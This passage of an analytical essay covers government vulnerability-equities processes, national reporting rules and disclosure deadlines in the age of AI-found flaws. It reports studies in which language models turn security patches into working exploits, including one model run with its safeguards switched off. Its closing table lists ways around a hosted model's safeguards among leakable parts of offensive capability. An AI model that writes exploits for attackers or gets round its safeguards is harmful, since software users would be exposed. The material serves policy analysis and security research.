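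Members consider how widely the product is used, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the help it would give attackers. They weigh these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or police work, and consider whether the government has another way to get the same result. They also consider how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known.

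The charter gives no weights or formula for combining these answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws in its own products, because other firms build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge. She doubts that a government board can do better.

The board also has options between disclosure and silence. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell allied governments about it, or, without revealing the flaw, advise selected organisations on how to protect themselves.

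If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year, or within about a day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw. An annual review suits a flaw that others are unlikely to find. The chance that someone else finds it between reviews is 5.7% at BUSBY's typical yearly rate, but about 60% if the rate is 20% every 90 days.

### Exceptions for suppliers and partners

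The board does not review every flaw. Zero Day reports that the process exempts flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. The charter is less definite, saying that such agreements could restrict the government's choices and leaving the details to a classified annex. The agency must still report these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has exempted.

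This exception is awkward because a seller who insists on secrecy may be planning to sell the same flaw to other customers, which strengthens the case for disclosing it. A government could refuse to buy on those terms, but some sellers would sell their exploits to someone else.

### The published figures

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws it kept secret and flaws that vendors fixed before it told them. Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws for its own attacks before disclosing them. A minor bug also counts as much toward the percentage as the flaw EternalBlue exploited, so an agency could disclose 91% of the flaws it finds and still keep all those most useful for attacks.

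The first official count came a decade later, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which lists 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The report omits the number of flaws that agencies submitted, so readers can't calculate the share that was disclosed. The 29 new disclosures would be about 91% of 32 new submissions, or 10% of 290.

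The ten reconsidered flaws hint at the stockpile's size, since the board had previously kept them. The board had about 100 older flaws if it releases a tenth of them in a typical year, or about 20 if it releases half. Healey's 2016 estimate that the government held dozens is compatible with either number. The board has not explained why it changed its mind about the ten. If others had started exploiting them, that would be rare direct evidence of how often outsiders find the flaws the government keeps.

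The law also requires the report to give the number of disclosed flaws that vendors are known to have patched. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. Without it, they cannot know whether giving up their access by disclosing a flaw made anyone safer. Anthropic does track patches, and counted 75 among the 530 serious flaws it had reported to maintainers by 22 May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io.

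Congress made these reports compulsory in 2019, retroactive to 2018. When Zero Day wrote about the 2023 report, it was the only unclassified one the government had released, and no later figures appear to be public. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified version with the number of flaws submitted and how many were excluded from review. Senator Ron Wyden published the 2023 report, and one of his aides said the public still could not tell how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

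### Flaws that AI models find

The 2017 charter still seems to be in force, although it was written for flaws that arrive a few at a time. If agencies used AI models to find 10,000 flaws in a year, every participating agency would have about 40 new ones to assess each working day. If they disputed only 5%, the board would face about 42 disagreements at each monthly meeting. Daniel and Healey argue that the process must change to handle the expected surge in flaws, and the security company Rapid7 has also called for an update.

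The government has so far built a separate system for flaws that AI models find. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage this clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. It collects reports of the flaws, validates them and removes duplicates. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it notifies vendors through VINCE, the reporting platform at CERT/CC's home institute. A CISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI doing the first sorting.

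Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much from the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but they expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. A clearinghouse can do little about a shortage of people to write and install patches.

The order's clearinghouse clause, quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, also raises a question of trust because it lists the NSA among those the Treasury must consult. *Policy Pulse* points out that the order doesn't specify how the flaws reach defenders. The order therefore leaves open whether an agency that sees a useful flaw in the queue may ask to delay or restrict its disclosure. Participation is voluntary, so a company worried about this can tell the vendor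 first.

Congress has been more concerned with the CVE Program, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would put the program under CISA by law.

### Does anyone review techniques?

As far as the public parts of the charter show, techniques do not enter review. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components. If the NSA had secretly invented fuzzing, it would have had to submit the photo-viewer flaw and every other flaw fuzzing found that met the conditions, but not fuzzing itself. Return-oriented programming would have escaped review entirely, because it is a way of using flaws rather than a flaw in a product.

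An attack on one cipher is a borderline case because it is arguably a weakness in every product that uses the cipher, whereas differential cryptanalysis in general is not. The classified annex may contain rules for methods, but nothing public suggests that it does.

The review criteria can protect a secret technique for finding flaws. Board members consider whether disclosing a flaw would reveal intelligence sources or methods, so an agency can argue for keeping a flaw secret because the patch might reveal how the agency found it. This argument is stronger when the technique finds more flaws, although more people are then at risk too.

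In 2016, the FBI avoided review of a tool after paying an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI explained that it had bought the use of the method without the rights to its technical details. It therefore did not know enough about any underlying flaw to submit it for review. An agency that pays only to use a tool can thus benefit from vulnerabilities that it never officially discovers.

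AI models widen this gap. An agency with a model that can find a flaw and write an exploit overnight has less need for a stockpile, because it can run the model when it has a target. Until then, it has no flaw to submit for review. Its offensive capability could therefore grow while the number of flaws under review falls.

Reviewing techniques would be harder than reviewing flaws because there is often no vendor to notify. But the board's intermediate options could still help. An agency could have its own country's products hardened against a technique without explaining why, much as IBM hardened DES without giving its reasons.

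The same executive order set up an assessment of new AI models, which is the closest thing to a government review of a tool. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes it as a framework from a group led by the NSA, with up to 30 days' access to a model before its developer releases it. The scheme is nominally voluntary. It concerns what companies may release and does not require the government to reveal its own techniques.

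The White House has refused to publish the framework, and in mid-October Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, arguing that early access gives the government a head start in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. That also gives outsiders reason to worry, because the same agencies would be judging how dangerous a model is and learning how to use it. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as export-control rules have long done for encryption and computer hardware.

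### Britain, Canada and Australia

GCHQ's own equities process, published in November 2018, also starts from a preference for disclosure. Each flaw first goes to a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including staff from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. Difficult cases go to a more senior board and then to the centre's chief executive, who can refer exceptional ones to the director of GCHQ and the foreign secretary. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret.

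In Britain, the head of a defensive organisation has more say over disclosure than any defender has on the American board, which decides by vote. But that organisation is part of GCHQ, and the departments responsible for commerce or energy have no permanent vote. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance, provides an outside check by examining how the British process works.

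GCHQ exempts flaws that an ally has already put through a similar review, so when the United States decides to keep a flaw secret, Britain can do the same without its own review. It also exempts flaws in software that the vendor no longer supports, because it assumes nobody would write a patch. But Microsoft did patch Windows XP in response to WannaCry, after support had ended.

Canada and Australia published shorter accounts in 2019. In both countries, the signals intelligence agency weighs the intelligence value of a flaw against the risk to the public, and prefers to disclose. Outsiders can't tell from either account how often the agency withholds a flaw.

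### China's two-day rule

China's rules apply mainly to flaws found by people outside the government. Since 1 September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report any vulnerability in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is ready unless they have consulted the vendor and the authorities. They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's vendor.

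Soon afterwards, in November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, and told the American foundation that maintains the library. The foundation was the right place to report it, but the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners include a Beijing branch of the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence agency) and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. A flaw that a vendor reports to get it fixed can therefore reach people who want to exploit it.

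The study does not trace any report from a vendor to an attack, and access to the reports does not prove that they were used in attacks. In 2022, Microsoft thought that a rise in Chinese use of zero-days was probably due to the rules being in effect for their first full year, but Chinese groups may also have become more skilled, or defenders may have become better at catching them.

The faster attackers can build an exploit, the more time the rule gives them to use it before a patch is ready. Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to write a patch and Chinese intelligence sees the report on the second day. If building an exploit takes 22 days, the median for human developers, attackers have 36 days to use it before the patch is ready. If an AI model builds it overnight, they have 57 days.

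China does not seem to have restricted public disclosure in response to American AI models. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared Chinese companies with the large American firms that received early access to Mythos Preview. The Chinese companies published more of their own flaws, whereas they would have published fewer if Beijing had told them to hold back. The share published by independent organisations did not change. These public records cannot show what the ministry did with the flaws before publication.

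### The European reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in a product they sell in the EU. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it, more information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Policy Pulse* notes that the platform was to launch without a way for companies' systems to submit reports automatically, so staff would have to enter them by hand while dealing with the attack.

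In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter objecting to an earlier draft of the law. They argued that dozens of government agencies would soon have access to a live list of unpatched flaws, which spies and criminals would want to steal. They also feared that some of those governments would use the flaws themselves, and asked for an explicit ban on doing so. The final law lets the response team that receives a report delay sharing it for security reasons. In exceptional cases, a manufacturer can have most of the details withheld from ENISA too.

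The store of unpatched flaws is probably small. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and Mosk cites an estimate that such flaws stay unpatched for an average of 34 days after somebody detects an attack. If manufacturers reported 90 a year, about eight would be unpatched at any one time. China's rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited, so its store should be far larger. If companies reported 5,000 a year and took 60 days to fix each, the ministry would know of more than 800 unpatched flaws at any one time.

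Those eight or so flaws would still be worth stealing, because each comes with evidence that it works against real targets. A first warning doesn't have to explain how to exploit the flaw, but a hint can be enough, as it was with Fastjson. However, at least one attacker already has each flaw, so a theft would spread an existing danger to more people. The duty could still do more good than harm if faster warnings help other countries find and protect victims before a patch exists, and if few outsiders get into the platform.

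## How long should a finder wait before publishing?

Most people and companies that find a flaw decide for themselves how long to wait before publishing it. The usual wait had been 90 days, but in November 2026 two of the most productive finders announced much shorter ones. Google's Project Zero plans to cut its wait to 30 days by January 2028, and Anthropic will allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. Shorter waits make sense if other people now find the same flaws within weeks and vendors can patch faster than they have been. Evidence is growing that others find the same flaws quickly, but it is less clear that volunteer maintainers can keep up.

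### From full disclosure to 90 days

In the 1990s CERT/CC usually kept a flaw quiet until the vendor had a fix, and some vendors took a very long time. Researchers who lost patience published everything on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Hernan (2000) announced CERT/CC's compromise to Bugtraq's readers in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. From 9 October, CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. It still refused to publish exploits, as Government Technology reported at the time.

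CERT/CC still follows the 45-day rule. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, the people who find them often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC rejects a shorter deadline because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and it thinks a tighter one wouldn't realistically help.

Other finders settled on longer periods. Google (2015) defended deadlines by citing CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 days and the 120 days allowed by ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Google's Project Zero had used a 90-day deadline since it began in 2014. Google added that attackers invest considerably more in finding vulnerabilities than defenders do, so attackers may already know about a flaw that is still secret from the public.

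A fixed deadline can leave users exposed when a patch is only days away. In January 2015 Google kept to its deadline and published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had nearly finished a patch.

In 2021 Project Zero also began to allow users time to install patches. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out, so details of a flaw patched on day 47 were published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90 and no grace period, the team published the details immediately. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

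### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial of announcing some details within about a week of reporting a flaw. It would name the vendor and product and give the report date and deadline, but disclose nothing about the flaw itself. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, wanted to shorten what he called the upstream patch gap. For example, even after a chip maker fixes a flaw in the software that runs its chip, phone owners stay vulnerable until phone makers add the fix to their own updates. If phone makers know that a report exists, they can ask the chip maker about it.

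Willis argued that these announcements would not help attackers because they contained no technical details. That was reasonable in 2025, when an expert still needed weeks to search a large product for vulnerabilities. An attacker with a capable AI model can now act on a product's name alone, though the products Project Zero studies are mostly obvious targets anyway.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that announcing flaws without saying how severe they were could cause needless panic. He pointed out that Google benefits when its announcements reduce confidence in a competitor's products. A reader replied that half the flaws then on Project Zero's list were in Google's own products.

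### What a deadline gains and costs

Every day of an embargo gives somebody else another chance to find the flaw. The following table shows how likely someone is to find it before the deadline, based on three of the earlier rediscovery estimates.

| Length of embargo | 5.7% a year | 13.5% a year | 20% every 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 1.8% | 11% |
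| 60 days | 1.0% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 3.5% | 20% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 4.7% | 26% |

A 90-day embargo was fairly safe at the rates in BUSBY's records (the first two columns), but not at the pace of the Android reports.

A shorter deadline helps customers only if it makes the vendor work faster or if they can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. If the vendor needs 80 days to write a patch, its customers are vulnerable for 80 days whatever the finder does. If the finder publishes on day 30, many attackers will almost certainly know about the flaw, where before there was only a chance that one did. A 30-day deadline therefore does not by itself reduce the danger from 20% to 7%.

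Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports and would patch each flaw on day 80 under a 90-day deadline or on day 25 under a 30-day one. If other people find 20% of the flaws every 90 days, they will find about 18 before the patch under the longer deadline and six under the shorter one, so the shorter deadline prevents about 12 secret discoveries. If they find 5.7% a year, it prevents fewer than one.

Now suppose that the vendor misses the 30-day deadline for some flaws and still patches those on day 80, and that publishing an unfixed flaw does five times as much harm as one secret discovery. At the faster rate of rediscovery, the shorter deadline is worthwhile if the vendor misses it for no more than about two flaws in 100. At 5.7% a year, the limit is about one in 570. The factor of five is invented. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks surged after disclosure, which suggests that the factor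 could be much higher, and a higher factor would lower both limits.

### Does publication make vendors hurry?

The best-known evidence that disclosure speeds up patching comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and estimated that at any given moment a vendor is about 2.4 times as likely to release a patch for a public flaw as for a similar undisclosed one (an increase of 137%). For a vendor whose chance of releasing a patch stays constant from day to day, disclosure would shorten a median wait of 60 days to about 25.

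Arora and colleagues also estimated that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. That alone does not justify immediate publication. If a vendor would have taken 60 days to patch a flaw kept private, publishing it immediately would leave customers with a public flaw for about 31 days instead of a secret one for 60. Whether that is better for them depends on how many attackers already knew about the flaw.

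Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so it is hard to be sure that disclosure caused the difference. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that analyses software data, used data from Arora and colleagues to plot how long vendors took to patch flaws from 2001 to 2003. The simple curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. This may be because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors hurry to fix those anyway. Arora and colleagues did find that vendors patched severe flaws faster, so a comparison that ignores severity could hide a real effect of disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is a later version of their study, published in *Information Systems Research*.

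The study is also old, and it measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works mainly by threatening publication. A vendor that expects the finder to relent has less reason to hurry. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded faster when CERT/CC was involved, perhaps because it had better contacts at the vendors and provided useful analysis. A finder might therefore get patches sooner by bringing in a coordinator as well as by shortening the deadline.

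### A patch gives the flaw away

Once a vendor releases a patch, the embargo protects much less, because attackers can compare the old and new code. Himanshu Anand, the eleventh person to report the same shop flaw, tried this with recent patches for React, a popular framework for building websites. According to The Decoder, he gave a language model the changed code and had a working exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced people days. He attacked only a test application on his own machine, and the exploit could make it stop responding but not take it over.

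Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically at Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave several of the company's models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The models had the changed code, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the original bug report or internet access. An attack counted as a success only if it worked on the version before the patch and failed on the one after it.

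Mythos Preview first had to make the program crash, which shows that an attacker has found the flaw and can trigger it. It did this for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then turned eight of the crashes into exploits that let an attacker run any code, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, produced two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

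Those patches had appeared in Mozilla's public code repository a median of 19 days before Firefox users could install them. An attacker watching the repository could have had an exploit more than two weeks before the update. However, the team tested the JavaScript component on its own. To take over a computer through the full browser, an attacker would normally also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which limits what a web page's code can access.

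Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs. Xiao and colleagues tested them on 21 flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. Mythos Preview made the machine crash for 18 of them within six hours, for a total of about $2,200. It also wrote eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, while the other models wrote none.

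For comparison, the team cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws. Microsoft's service for updating company computers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them, and forces them to restart on day 11. A company that followed this reasonably quick schedule would still have been much slower than Mythos Preview.

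These results have led finders to different conclusions about how long to hold back details after a patch. Silvanovich thinks a further wait is no longer meaningful and may even put users at risk by creating a false sense of secrecy. She treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The security company VulnCheck goes further. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors up to 120 days but counts any published patch as public disclosure.

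Anthropic will still usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Its experiment gives some support for waiting, because Mythos Preview failed to write an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches. A full report on one of those flaws might give an attacker the missing step. But the models tried each patch only a few times. Attackers can try more often and use newer models, so the benefit of waiting probably won't last.

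### The new deadlines

Under its new "Full X" policy, Project Zero publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a patch. X has been 90 since 13 November 2026, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team tried a similar policy in 2020, waiting the full 90 days by default even if the vendor patched early. It later switched to the 90+30 rule.

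The next table shows how many days users have to install a patch before Project Zero publishes the details. A negative number means the details are public before the patch is available.

| Patch ready on | 90+30 rule | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Day 47 | 30 | 43 | 13 | −17 |
| Day 83 | 30 | 7 | −23 | −53 |
| Day 100 | 20 with a grace period, otherwise −10 | −10 | −40 | −70 |

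Full 90 is more lenient than the old rule for vendors that patch within 60 days and stricter for those that take longer. It also gives vendors a reason to finish early, since each day they save gives their users another day before publication. By 2028, a vendor will have to patch within about three weeks to give its users even a week.

Silvanovich also gives a practical reason for the simpler rule. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a vendor about each flaw to agree on whether it was fixed, which became unmanageable as the team began to find far more flaws. Under Full X, a computer can work out the publication date. The remaining exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. The team will still occasionally give more time for hardware flaws, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

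Anthropic announced its own changes three days later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) sets out the old and new periods.

| Anthropic's rule | Until the end of 2026 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
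| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's terms are more flexible than Project Zero's. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will also agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing an internet standard.

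The policy also covers findings that reflect a pattern across many projects, and this is the closest of these deadlines to a rule for techniques. Before publishing, Anthropic aims to warn the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support needed to respond. It sets no number of days for this, which is understandable because nobody can say when the last affected project will be safe. But if rediscovery is quick, someone else may publish the pattern while Anthropic is still looking for people to warn.

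A flexible deadline is less convincing. In June 2026, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. When Anthropic announced its new policy, it still held overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. Maintainers who saw this may expect extra time again.

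Garrity also found the wording contradictory, because Anthropic promised both to share details as soon as a patch came out and to wait before publishing full technical details. The new policy has the same two sentences with shorter time periods. Presumably Anthropic means to publish a brief notice first and the technical explanation later, but a maintainer planning a release would want to be sure.

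### OpenAI's open-ended policy

By contrast, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which was still in place in July 2026, does not commit the company to a strict timeline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, including when attackers are using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor has not acted "with appropriate diligence".

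OpenAI wrote in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need closer collaboration and more time to fix properly. Anthropic reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that models also help to write the fixes. Both could be right, depending on the flaw. A model can easily add a missing length check, but a mistake in a protocol's design may require several companies to change their products together.

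An open-ended policy protects users from the publication of an unfixed flaw on an arbitrary date, but it leaves them exposed for longer if the vendor is slow. OpenAI can still publish without the vendor's consent if it thinks the vendor is taking too long. But the vendor doesn't know when that would happen, so it can't plan for it, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI treats all vendors alike.

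### Can vendors keep up?

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports the most flaws to. They worried mainly that cutting the disclosure deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts that delaying disclosure still has some short-term benefit, so Project Zero shortened its deadline in stages.

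The vendors also feared that a strict deadline would distort their priorities. If Project Zero reports a moderate flaw with a 30-day deadline and a student reports a much worse one with no deadline, a company may fix the moderate flaw first to avoid bad publicity. The same could happen to a project that receives reports from both Anthropic and OpenAI, since only Anthropic sets a deadline. Some vendors might also decide they could never meet a 30-day deadline and stop trying.

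Silvanovich answers both concerns with the same gradual schedule, which she calls "challenging but realistic". She hopes vendors will improve enough to fix all reported flaws quickly, including the student's. This is plausible for Google's main corporate targets, because large companies can hire people and automate their testing, but it is harder to see how a volunteer would do it.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Marcus Hutchins, who stopped most copies of WannaCry, told his followers that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken no more than 30 days to fix each flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31.

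This is encouraging, but those volunteers had a 90-day deadline at the time. If they were already finishing within 30 days, they can easily meet the new deadline, but it won't make them much faster. Project Zero also sends carefully checked reports, which take less work to confirm than most. Anthropic's record is less reassuring. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, though many of those reports were recent.

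The number of reports a maintainer receives matters more than the deadline on each. A volunteer who can fix four flaws a month can comfortably meet a 30-day deadline if she receives two reports a month. If she receives six, her backlog grows by two every month. She starts missing 30-day deadlines after about two months and 90-day deadlines after about six, so a longer deadline only postpones the problem. VulnCheck, cited by ITPro, counted 100,000 vulnerabilities found in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, so many maintainers may be in this position.

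Anthropic tries to limit the load on maintainers by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, and it includes a suggested patch where it can. These steps probably help an overworked volunteer more than another 60 days before publication. But she may receive reports from a dozen finders, and none of them controls how many she gets in total.

Supporters of shorter deadlines reply that attackers won't wait for maintainers. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told ITPro that the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". That is a good reason for vendors to hurry, but it doesn't show that publishing an unfixed flaw helps the people who use the software. If a maintainer is already working as fast as she can, publication adds to the number of attackers without speeding up the patch.

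Shorter embargoes may also help when maintainers use AI. In a May 2026 post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a contributor worried that companies train their models on what people type into public AI services. If a maintainer asks such a service to fix a secret flaw, a later model might help someone else find it. Training and releasing a model usually takes months, so a 30-day embargo would probably end before that could happen. The post describes a possible risk rather than a known case.

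### Should severity set the date?

Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws than for minor ones. Project Zero gives the same time for all flaws because Silvanovich thinks attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. She says vendors can reasonably accept the risk of a small information leak, but that this doesn't make the leak any less available to attackers.

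Even if she is right about the likelihood, the expected harm from a secret discovery is its probability multiplied by the damage, so severity also matters. But a severe flaw makes both waiting and publishing without a patch more dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 reports, doubling the damage that every flaw can do doubles the harm from each, so the break-even point is still about two missed deadlines in 100. Severity alone therefore doesn't show whether a deadline should be longer or shorter.

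The better argument for setting deadlines by severity is that maintainers have limited time. With two deadlines, they know which flaws to fix first, and this partly answers the worry about distorted priorities. Arora and colleagues found that vendors already tend to fix severe flaws first, but a single deadline for everything may push them to work in order of arrival instead.

Project Zero needs such a system less because it reports only flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic also reports many minor ones, and giving a volunteer 30 days for all of them would be unreasonable. The two organisations therefore disagree partly because they report different ranges of flaws.

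If the publication date depends on severity, someone has to rate each flaw. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, who can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. The company makes an exception if it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Letting the finder decide may not be better, since Garrity notes that Claude rated its findings as more severe than outside reviewers did.

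Experts also misjudge how easy a flaw will be to exploit, which is separate from how much damage it could do. Xiao and colleagues tested 21 Windows flaws, 14 of which Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated as unlikely. A disclosure date based on such ratings would have allowed too much time for some of the flaws that a model could exploit.

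### Proving a finding without revealing it

A finder who waits for a deadline cannot show anyone the flaw until then, and another finder may publish it first. A hash commitment lets the finder prove later that they already had it. The finder immediately publishes the hash of a file containing the details, then publishes the file after the embargo. Carlini and colleagues used hash commitments for many of their findings.

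Anthropic does this on a large scale. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each file records the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and several other details. The file also contains the hash of the code that demonstrates the attack, so Anthropic can't quietly substitute better code later. The company fixes the order of the entries and removes the spaces between them, because even one extra space would produce a completely different hash. It then hashes the file with SHA-3-512, a standard function.

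The commitment has to keep the flaw hidden until the file is published. Nobody knows how to work backwards from a SHA-3 hash, but an attacker can guess what the file says and check whether the hash matches. If the file contained only a project's name and a line number, the attacker could try every line number in 10,000 projects of a million lines each. That is ten billion guesses, which a good graphics card could try in under a minute. Anthropic's files contain whole paragraphs of description, which nobody could guess word for word. A finder with a shorter file can get the same protection by adding a long random number to it before hashing it.

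The commitment also has to prevent the finder from substituting a different file later. If someone could make two files with the same hash, they could publish the hash now and later reveal whichever file proved more impressive. Flame's developers did something similar with MD5 when they transferred Microsoft's signature from one certificate to another. No one has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA3-512 hash.

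A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the finder discovered it independently. A dishonest finder could also commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by never removing a hash from its public list, even if it withdraws the finding. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A sceptic should count only from the day someone outside the company could have seen the hash. A finder who wants a firmer date can send the hash to a public archive or print it in a newspaper.

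Anthropic publishes only the hash and the date before it tells the maintainer. It adds the severity once it has sent the report, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. This gives attackers much less to work with than Project Zero's announcements, which name the product within about a week. It also gives nothing useful to the phone makers that Willis hoped to alert.

Finders also cannot use these lists to discover that they have found the same flaw. Two people who describe one flaw in different words get unrelated hashes, so nobody can see the overlap until both publish their files. Duplicates can also go unnoticed within one organisation. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after realising that many of its entries were duplicates.

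## Which parts of an AI system's offensive capability can be taken back?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It cannot take back a stolen copy of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because the thief can run the copy on their own computers. The other parts of the capability are harder to take back than access to the company's servers but easier than stolen weights.

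An AI system's offensive capability has several parts, and each can leak without the others. For example, a security firm might use a hosted model to search the photo viewer for flaws. An employee logs in to an account and sends a request. Safeguards check the request and the answer. The model's weights do the searching, and a layer of software gives the model the viewer's code and lets it run tests. The search adds to a list of known flaws. The developer also has the training method that produced the weights.

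| Part | Who can revoke it | How fast | What a leaked copy is still worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts and access keys | The company hosting the model | Minutes to hours after it notices | Nothing, but the thief keeps any exploits the model has written for him |
| A way around the safeguards | The company hosting the model | Days to weeks | Little on that model, though it may work on others |
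| The list of flaws already found | Vendors, then users who install patches | Days to years | A way into every machine without the patch |
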